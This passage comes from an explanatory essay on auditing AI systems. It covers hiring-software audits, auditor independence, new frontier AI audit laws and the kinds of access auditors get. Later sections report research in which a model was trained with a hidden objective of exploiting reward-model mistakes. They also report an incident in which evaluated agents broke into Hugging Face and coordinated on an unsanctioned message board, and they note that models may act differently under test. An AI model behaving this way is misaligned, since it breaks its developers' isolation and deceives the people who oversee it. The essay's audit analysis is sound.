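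ORCAA was less demanding about checking the answers. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the US think tank Brookings, objects that ORCAA examined documents without independently analysing HireVue's data or testing its models. ORCAA acknowledged that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes were complete. On validity, it asked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have produced, not whether people with high scores did well in their jobs. Landers (2020), in *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary*, set out to assess HireVue against a different criterion, best practice in organisational psychology.

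HireVue publicised the favourable part of ORCAA's audit. Its *Industry leadership* quotes ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In another announcement, HireVue described the audited case as "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it was not necessarily representative of the company's business. Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and requiring people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read it.

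HireVue told The Markup that the report was public, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. In *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, a notice on the consultancy's website, Appel (2021) tells readers to download the report from HireVue, so the audited company controlled its distribution. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, which left HireVue to explain it.

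The start-up pymetrics, which recommends job applicants based on how they play games, accepted much tougher terms. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe an audit that computer scientists from Northeastern University conducted in summer 2020. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper, they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

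| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company paid a consultancy | The company paid a grant to the university before receiving the findings |
| Scope | One use of the software, covering fairness and bias | Five questions about the company's fairness claims, agreed by contract |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, data and tests that the company did not know about in advance |
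| Publication | The company distributed the report | The auditors had the final say, after giving the company 30 days to fix problems |

The Northeastern team read the code from real client projects and tried to make the software produce a biased model, for instance by feeding it false data about a client's best employees. They failed, but they found that nothing in the software would stop a pymetrics employee from releasing an untested model. They considered a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer a reasonable safeguard against this. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed.

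Brookings points out that the Northeastern academics, who had other sources of income, did the more thorough audit, while ORCAA, a consultancy that depends on its fees, did the weaker one. Two cases can't show that money was the reason. And although the Northeastern team checked more thoroughly, ORCAA asked broader questions, which fits Bogen's observation that scope and independence vary separately.

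### An honest audit with a narrow scope

Before the audit began, the Northeastern auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio or the choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games measured anything relevant to job performance, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists.

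An honest auditor working within these limits can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software recommends 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. The selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so the auditor correctly reports ratios of 1.00 for sex and for race. But the rate for Black women is two-thirds of the rate for Black men or white women.

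Wilson and colleagues defend the audit's limits. They say that US regulators had proposed the rule and the metric, and that auditors need clear criteria in advance to reach a verdict. pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and sex, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed the company to legal challenges. They also defend taking payment, arguing that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective.

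These are reasonable arguments, and the paper lists its exclusions in unusual detail. People who hear only the company's version may still get the wrong impression. Frida Polli of pymetrics, one of the paper's authors, compared bias testing to emissions testing in an interview with TechTarget and described an algorithm that satisfies the four-fifths rule as "basically free of bias".

Sloane, in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, worries that audits can legitimise tools that should not exist because they rest on pseudoscience. The Northeastern audit could not address that concern about pymetrics. The auditors saw confidential results from the company's own validation studies and urged it to publish them, but they did not evaluate the games. New York legislators and officials now require every auditor of a covered tool, however independent, to calculate ratios for the combinations of race and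 sex that the Northeastern auditors left out.

### Rules, registers and funds

One common remedy is to forbid auditors from having other business ties to the companies they audit. The Digital Services Act bars firms from auditing a platform if they have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. Brookings would also require payment before the auditor delivers the findings, and would let auditors publish them with only narrow exceptions for trade secrets. These rules address the conflict that corrupted Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. They would have helped less in Gujarat, where the ordinary audit fee was enough to compromise auditors.

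A cap on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client has the same weakness. A Gujarat team with a full list of 15 plants would have earned about 7% of its fees from each, if they all paid the same. It could have survived losing one, but a reputation for strictness might have discouraged many of the others from hiring it.

California and Virginia have begun to regulate AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026) summarises the new laws. It is by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills. California's AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that would check whether AI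 developers follow the law and their own safety protocols. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

California's register of auditors will probably make little difference to their honesty unless someone repeats a sample of the audits and the state removes firms whose work fails that check. A register shows the state who is conducting audits and could let it exclude those who cheat. But Gujarat's regulator already certified auditors and could remove them, and false readings were still common because hardly anyone checked them.

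The British government is moving more slowly. It plans to convene a consortium that will first draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and later work towards certifying or registering individual professionals. It considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods but judged the market too immature for either. It also feared that certifying methods might suggest a consensus that does not exist. None of the steps it has announced would change who hires or pays the auditor. Better professional standards could still help careful firms compete. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market protects such firms from being undercut.

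Koivula and Tlaie's proposal is closer to the Gujarat system. They want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund. Each company could contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. After a set period, an assessor would have to move to a different company.

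This plan would take the selection and payment of auditors away from the company being assessed, but it includes no unannounced backchecks and no bonus for accuracy. Companies could stop contributing unless a law required them to continue. They would also have a say in the approved methods, along with academics and non-profits, so they would keep some influence over the scope of audits.

When audits are voluntary, companies can also decline them. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear she will find a problem that the company can't fix, and that it could then no longer claim ignorance. A stricter or randomly assigned auditor would presumably deter more companies. Strong independence rules are therefore likely to work best where the law requires audits, or at least gives audited firms some legal protection.

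Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on reducing pollution, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

### What distance costs the auditor

Auditors who keep their distance from a client may not know it well enough to find problems. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can matter in complex settings such as financial auditing, where auditors have to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments there might last longer than a year. Machine-learning systems can be just as hard to learn. The Northeastern auditors needed internal manuals, a day of briefings from pymetrics staff, and technical help to run the code.

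Short and colleagues found that inspection teams with more training and experience recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience helped less. Teams recorded fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning inspectors tend to look for the problems they found last time and may become too friendly with the managers. Familiarity with the client may be more valuable when auditing AI than when inspecting factories, since a flaw in a training process is harder to see than a locked fire exit.

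Auditors can also gain knowledge through access, without a long commercial relationship. pymetrics gave its auditors code and data, but they still chose their own tests and controlled the final report. Many companies are less willing to share. The UK government identifies lack of access to information as a barrier to assurance, and attributes it partly to firms' worries about confidentiality. A law could require access without letting the company being audited choose the auditor. Some frontier AI developers already give embedded outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's.

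### Independence and the criterion

Independence makes auditors more honest about whether a system meets a criterion, but it does not expand what they check. The randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat measured the same pollutants against the same limits as before, and it was not their job to judge whether 150 milligrams was a safe limit. If New York adopted the entire Gujarat system, job seekers could trust the published ratios more, but auditors would still have no duty to check whether a tool's scores predict good work.

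Independence probably matters more when the legal criterion is vague, because the auditor then has to decide what it means. FTI was willing to judge X's policies for itself even though X was paying, and an assigned auditor would risk less by doing so. But FTI could make that judgement only because the Digital Services Act requires auditors to assess whether a platform's safeguards are effective.

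## Can audits of frontier AI developers judge more than the developer's own rules?

The developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, write many of their own safety rules. In a safety framework, a developer describes which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results it will treat as a warning, and how it will respond. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026, but lets them choose the thresholds. An auditor who checks a developer only against its own framework is in much the same position as EY, which judged Facebook by Meta's definitions.

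In a hypothetical case, a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under its framework, the developer gives the model an exam of 100 questions about laboratory work, and a score of 80 or more triggers stricter safeguards. The model scores 74, so the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards. An auditor repeats the exam, also gets 74, and confirms that the developer followed its framework. The audit settles the conformity question, but it does not show that the exam measures the ability to help with a weapon, that a model scoring 74 is safe, or that the model's benefits justify any remaining danger. Whether the benefits justify the danger is part of the purpose question.

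The industry accepts that outsiders may look further than this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, separates "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders review the developer's own tests, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Even a confirmatory assessor may ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to create a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, and whether the results support the decision to release the model. Such an assessor could tell the hypothetical developer that its exam was poor. But the Forum expects confirmatory assessors to work within the developer's framework, and it lets developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

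### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will soon require yearly independent audits of AI developers. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws for large AI developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audit requirement goes a significant step further.

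The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

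- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside the definition.

From 2028, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using its models inside the company. Each year it must hire an outside auditor to assess its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", the part of the law that contains these duties. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends ways to improve compliance. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the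 developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its policies.

None of these tasks requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The hypothetical developer described how it chose its threshold of 80, ran the exam and acted on the result as promised. If its managers also reviewed the safeguards before release, the auditor can report substantial compliance. The developer could then raise the threshold to 90, publish a justification within 30 days and pass again, because the law does not require the auditor to judge the justification. Developers also have a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

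The text does allow a broader judgement in one respect, because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An audit of compliance with the whole section should cover that ban. If the developer called its model safe while its own scientists were warning that its tests missed the most dangerous capabilities, the auditor would have grounds to report a violation. An honest developer with bad tests probably would not be violating the ban.

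Outside standards could also let auditors look beyond the developer's own rules. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If one of those standards eventually included a threshold for dangerous abilities, an auditor could at least ask why the developer had chosen a different one.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to keep the client has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. The auditor may see all "reasonably necessary" materials, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking.

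The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor wrote.

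The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. A company that first meets the size thresholds after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Nobody yet knows how strictly auditors will read the law, or who they will be. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, predicts a shortage of qualified auditors at first because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

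A developer may follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the Illinois rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois, a condition that California and New York do not impose.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement, a two-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

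Each company agreed to set up internal controls for its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the agreement's wording. The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The hypothetical developer intended its stricter safeguards to start at a score of 80, so they were operating as intended when they stayed off at 74.

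Part of the accord is more demanding because it describes a result, not just a procedure. Under it, a company's controls should ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a model broke into an outside system, an auditor could report that the controls had failed even if the company had fully followed its own policy. Three of the signatories had disclosed such incidents before they signed.

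Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. This gap is real, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

On 3 December the companies agreed to the timetable described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

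| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

A company can thus hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor could use that month to argue for better standards, but one who helped design the controls would later be judging their own work, a conflict Desai warns about. Stan also notes that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

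### A proposal for deeper audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and also evaluate the company against regulations and industry best practice. Auditors would be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's, and would check that the tests measure the right thing and reflect real use. Instead of relying on the exam, an auditor of the hypothetical developer could run a supervised trial of whether the model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks.

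The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, because a model can cause harm before its release. A finding would lapse once the conditions behind it changed, for instance after a major update to the model.

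Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 is the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they need more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company more fully. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

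Greater confidence in a finding does not improve the criterion. A level 4 audit that checked only whether the hypothetical developer's model had scored below 80 would establish this almost beyond doubt, without testing whether 80 was a suitable threshold. The proposal reduces this problem somewhat because auditors examine more of the company at higher levels and, separately, have power over the criteria.

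To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, a stronger measure than California's auditor register. But Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay, and say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study.

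Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that already assess frontier models and would probably get more of this work. A harder problem is that "industry best practice" in such a young field largely means what a few developers already do. An auditor who compares one developer with the others can tell whether it lags behind, but may miss a weakness they all share, as the actuaries did when every health tool predicted cost. The proposal takes the validity question seriously, but none of its eight principles covers whether a company should be developing a more capable model at all.

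### What different kinds of access allow

Auditors who are free to choose their own criteria still need evidence to apply them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from a model's outputs, from its internal workings, and from information about how the developer built and deployed it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may be able to conclude | What stays uncertain |
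|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | The model can produce a particular harmful answer | Whether other prompts would produce worse ones |
| Model internals | Calculate which inputs are likely to defeat the safeguards, retrain the model, study its internal activity | How well the safeguards withstand a strong attack, and whether training has merely suppressed a dangerous ability | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
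| Documents and staff | Read training data, code and internal test results, and interview employees | Whether the company kept its promises and took account of unfavourable results | Whether the documents describe the model accurately |

With outputs only, bad news is much more conclusive than good news. One harmful answer proves that the model can give it, whereas thousands of harmless answers prove rather little. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that an auditor sees no failure in 3,000 random prompts is

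(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which equals about 5% when *p* is 0.001. A perfect run of 3,000 prompts is therefore still compatible with one failure in every 1,000. A model that received a million similar prompts a day could then fail 1,000 times a day. Attackers make matters worse, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

Auditors can search for weaknesses more efficiently if they have access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. With the weights, an auditor can compute how small changes to the input would change the output, and use this to find prompts that defeat the safeguards. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. If a few hours of fine-tuning bring back an ability that safety training seemed to have removed, the training had not removed it, and a thief who stole the weights could recover it too. Failing to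 bring the ability back is weaker evidence that it is gone, since someone else might try harder.

Neither kind of access shows how the company makes decisions, which an auditor can learn only from records and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

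Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. They also describe measures that would let outsiders study a model without leaking it, such as secure premises and legal agreements. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, but it is unclear whether the auditor may demand the weights. A developer could argue that the weights aren't "reasonably necessary" for checking whether it followed its framework. That would be a fair argument in a pure compliance audit, but a poor one if the auditor wanted to know whether the developer's safeguards work.

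### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a flaw that nobody had described to them. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. It had apparently acquired a general objective of giving answers that, according to the documents, reward models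 would score highly, even at the user's expense.

The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts to expose the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

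This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The task was also easier than a real audit because the training data included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit, so a team that searched in the right place could find a direct clue. A harmful objective that arose by accident might leave no such clue. The teams were also looking for a flaw that definitely existed, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop looking.

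Even a perfect search of this kind looks only for departures from the developer's intended objective, and does not judge the objective itself. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot to maximise the hours that lonely people spend with it. An auditor who studied every part of the model might find exactly that objective, and would have to report that nothing was hidden.

### An investigation with no preset metric

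During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, some of the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The next month, METR, a non-profit evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that many of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

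An auditor applying the White House accord would have found one clear failure, that models had accessed an outside system in an unintended way. METR's findings are more useful for preventing a repeat. The secret message board points to a weakness in how OpenAI separated its agents, and the agents' apparent motive suggests a problem with what they had learned to care about. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. It is also hard to see how anyone could have written the right metric beforehand, such as the number of agents using the message board, without knowing that the board existed.

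METR could still judge the agents against obvious expectations, because they were supposed to stay isolated and out of other people's computers. The inquiry therefore fits the definition of an audit, but its remit let the investigators follow what they found. Its limitation is that one incident can't show how common the behaviour is. To find that out, OpenAI or an auditor would need a metric that counts similar events over many evaluations. METR also had the advantage of starting from a known break-in, and its conclusion about motive is an inference.

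### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator already inside a company might notice such problems before an outsider reports a break-in. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and to admit outside evaluators who could verify the slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made separate arrangements.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for several outside organisations, including METR. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

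These terms are better than those of many commissioned audits. HireVue, for instance, controlled the distribution of ORCAA's report. An evaluator working on site can also ask questions that a document request would miss. But OpenAI has a say in which questions its assessors ask, because it agrees the scope with them.

Critics attacked Amodei's plan before either company announced its terms. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had promised that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

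Chiodo's objection seems too strong. A report might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, and publishing that would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the developer. The Illinois rule that developers must describe and justify their redactions would help a little, but letting someone outside the company read the full text would help more. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

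The other objection is that evaluators may come to identify with the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short and colleagues' findings about returning factory inspectors give the objection some support, and an evaluator who shares an office for months may be more susceptible than an inspector who only visits. Keeping the same organisation but rotating its evaluators might limit the friendships while preserving some knowledge of the company.

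Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI also let their evaluators in voluntarily. The evaluators may say that a safety threshold is too lax, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do. But no law requires the evaluators to consider whether a threshold is too lax, or the company to respond if they say it is.

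Amodei's original plan concerned how fast anyone should build more capable models, so it would have brought evaluators close to the purpose question. But they would only have confirmed that companies had slowed down as promised, while someone else decided how much of a slowdown was enough.

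## Do audits entrench the values their criteria start from?

Some critics think that audits which take someone else's choices as given also make those choices harder to change. Their argument draws on research into accounting, employment law and university rankings, much of it older than AI auditing. It has five steps:

1. A criterion expresses values, because someone has decided what to measure and how much is enough.
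2. Organisations reshape themselves to meet the criterion.
3. Passing the audit gives an organisation legitimacy with courts, regulators and the public.
4. Organisations, auditors and regulators invest in the criterion, which makes it costly to change.
5. The values behind the criterion therefore become harder to contest than they would have been without the audit.

The claim that criteria express values is mostly conceptual. New York's auditors compare selection rates by race and sex because legislators decided that those gaps matter, and they ignore age because legislators left it out. The claims about reshaping, legitimacy and cost are empirical, and each could be true of one audit and false of another. The conclusion that values become harder to contest also rests on an unstated empirical assumption, that the added legitimacy and cost hinder critics more than a published criterion helps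 them by giving them something to attack.

### Organisations that make themselves auditable

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with unintended harmful effects. LSE's summary of this research describes how British organisations adopted numerical performance measures so that inspectors would have something to inspect.

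*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) gives the example of British universities, which must now report the social and economic impact of their research. They need staff to document that impact, and projects whose impact is easy to document presumably become more attractive. Power also cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was an economists' concept until accounting turned it into a fact hospitals could act on. This may help explain why developers of health software chose medical spending as their target, since billing systems already recorded it for every patient.

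The best-known evidence that rankings reshape what they measure comes from American law schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school staff about the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The rankings rewarded high admission test scores, so schools moved scholarship money from poorer students to applicants with better scores. Some schools put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count. Administrators who thought the rankings were misleading still did these things, because applicants and employers used the rankings.

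An audit can entrench values only if it influences behaviour, and most audits put less pressure on organisations than rankings do. A law school can always lose its place in the rankings to a rival, whereas a company that clears a fixed threshold can stop improving. New York's law set no pass mark and few audits were published under it, so it probably changed hiring very little.

### Symbols of compliance

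*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, describes how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures, which personnel managers promoted as signs of compliance. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. An anti-harassment policy with a complaint procedure helps to show this.

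Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using more than a thousand federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often as the period went on. Employers thus influenced the standard by which courts judged them, much as Meta did when its auditor adopted "management's definition" of vague legal terms.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of courts and AI audits, though the ruling on DNA software in *United States v. Anderson* is one example of such deference. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay from ICLR Blogposts, goes further, claiming that audits protect companies from lawsuits and discourage regulators from investigating. But it offers no evidence that either happens regularly, and the company lawyers who discourage audits evidently expect the opposite. The legitimacy argument therefore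 applies mainly to companies that expect to pass or can keep a bad report private.

### Why a criterion becomes costly to change

Power (2019) tries to explain why audits spread despite decades of criticism, focusing on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported figure back to its source. Power argues that people who produce these records year after year come to treat the figures as plain facts, even if they know what the figures leave out, and start using the same methods elsewhere. The paper does not test this theory of how entrenchment might work.

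*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up three criticisms of the original book: it focused on Britain, it lacked a mechanism, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to choose cases because they show the effect in question. A researcher who studies only organisations that audits have distorted can describe the distortion well but can't estimate how often it happens. The audit trail provides a mechanism, but it doesn't correct this sampling problem.

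A criterion also becomes harder to replace once companies have written software to calculate it, auditors have trained staff to check it, and lawyers have learned to defend it. An official criterion can make a stricter one legally riskier to adopt, which was part of the argument for leaving combinations of race and sex out of the pymetrics audit.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, makes the related argument in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits risk entrenching the power of technology companies, because large firms can absorb procedural rules as a cost of doing business while legislators neglect stricter limits. This argument concerns who gains power and what legislators have time for, so it could hold even if every audit criterion changed each year. AI Now also credits uninvited audits with spurring campaigns against harmful AI, mainly citing a study of facial analysis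 software. That study and its aftermath are the best available test of the entrenchment argument.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The software guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. None of the companies' documentation reported how well the software did on existing tests.

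Those tests would have revealed little anyway. A US government benchmark from 2015 was meant to be geographically diverse, but only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women, while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in it, and a dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels.

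Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which might have satisfied a buyer. But the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who accounted for at least 61% of them at every company.

The companies received the paper, without company names, in December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

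| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that companies reshape their products to meet a criterion. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, and Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had large gaps. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the follow-up can't show whether they were improving too, or how much the three targets would have improved without the audit.

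IBM also ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The company had adopted the criterion but counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, and this change made a roughly fivefold difference.

### What the criterion took for granted

The criteria used in Gender Shades reflected value judgements. The audit treated gender as binary because the companies' software did, though Buolamwini and Gebru criticised this as reductive. They defined accountability as reporting performance by group and working to close the gaps, and said that consent and redress also mattered but were outside their focus. A company could therefore meet this definition without considering whether software should guess people's gender from their faces.

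*Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, warns against treating the benchmark in this kind of audit as a goal. A narrow audit can concentrate pressure on the worst failures, but companies may then improve only the tasks and groups that the auditors chose. Guessing gender, for example, is a different task from identifying a person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

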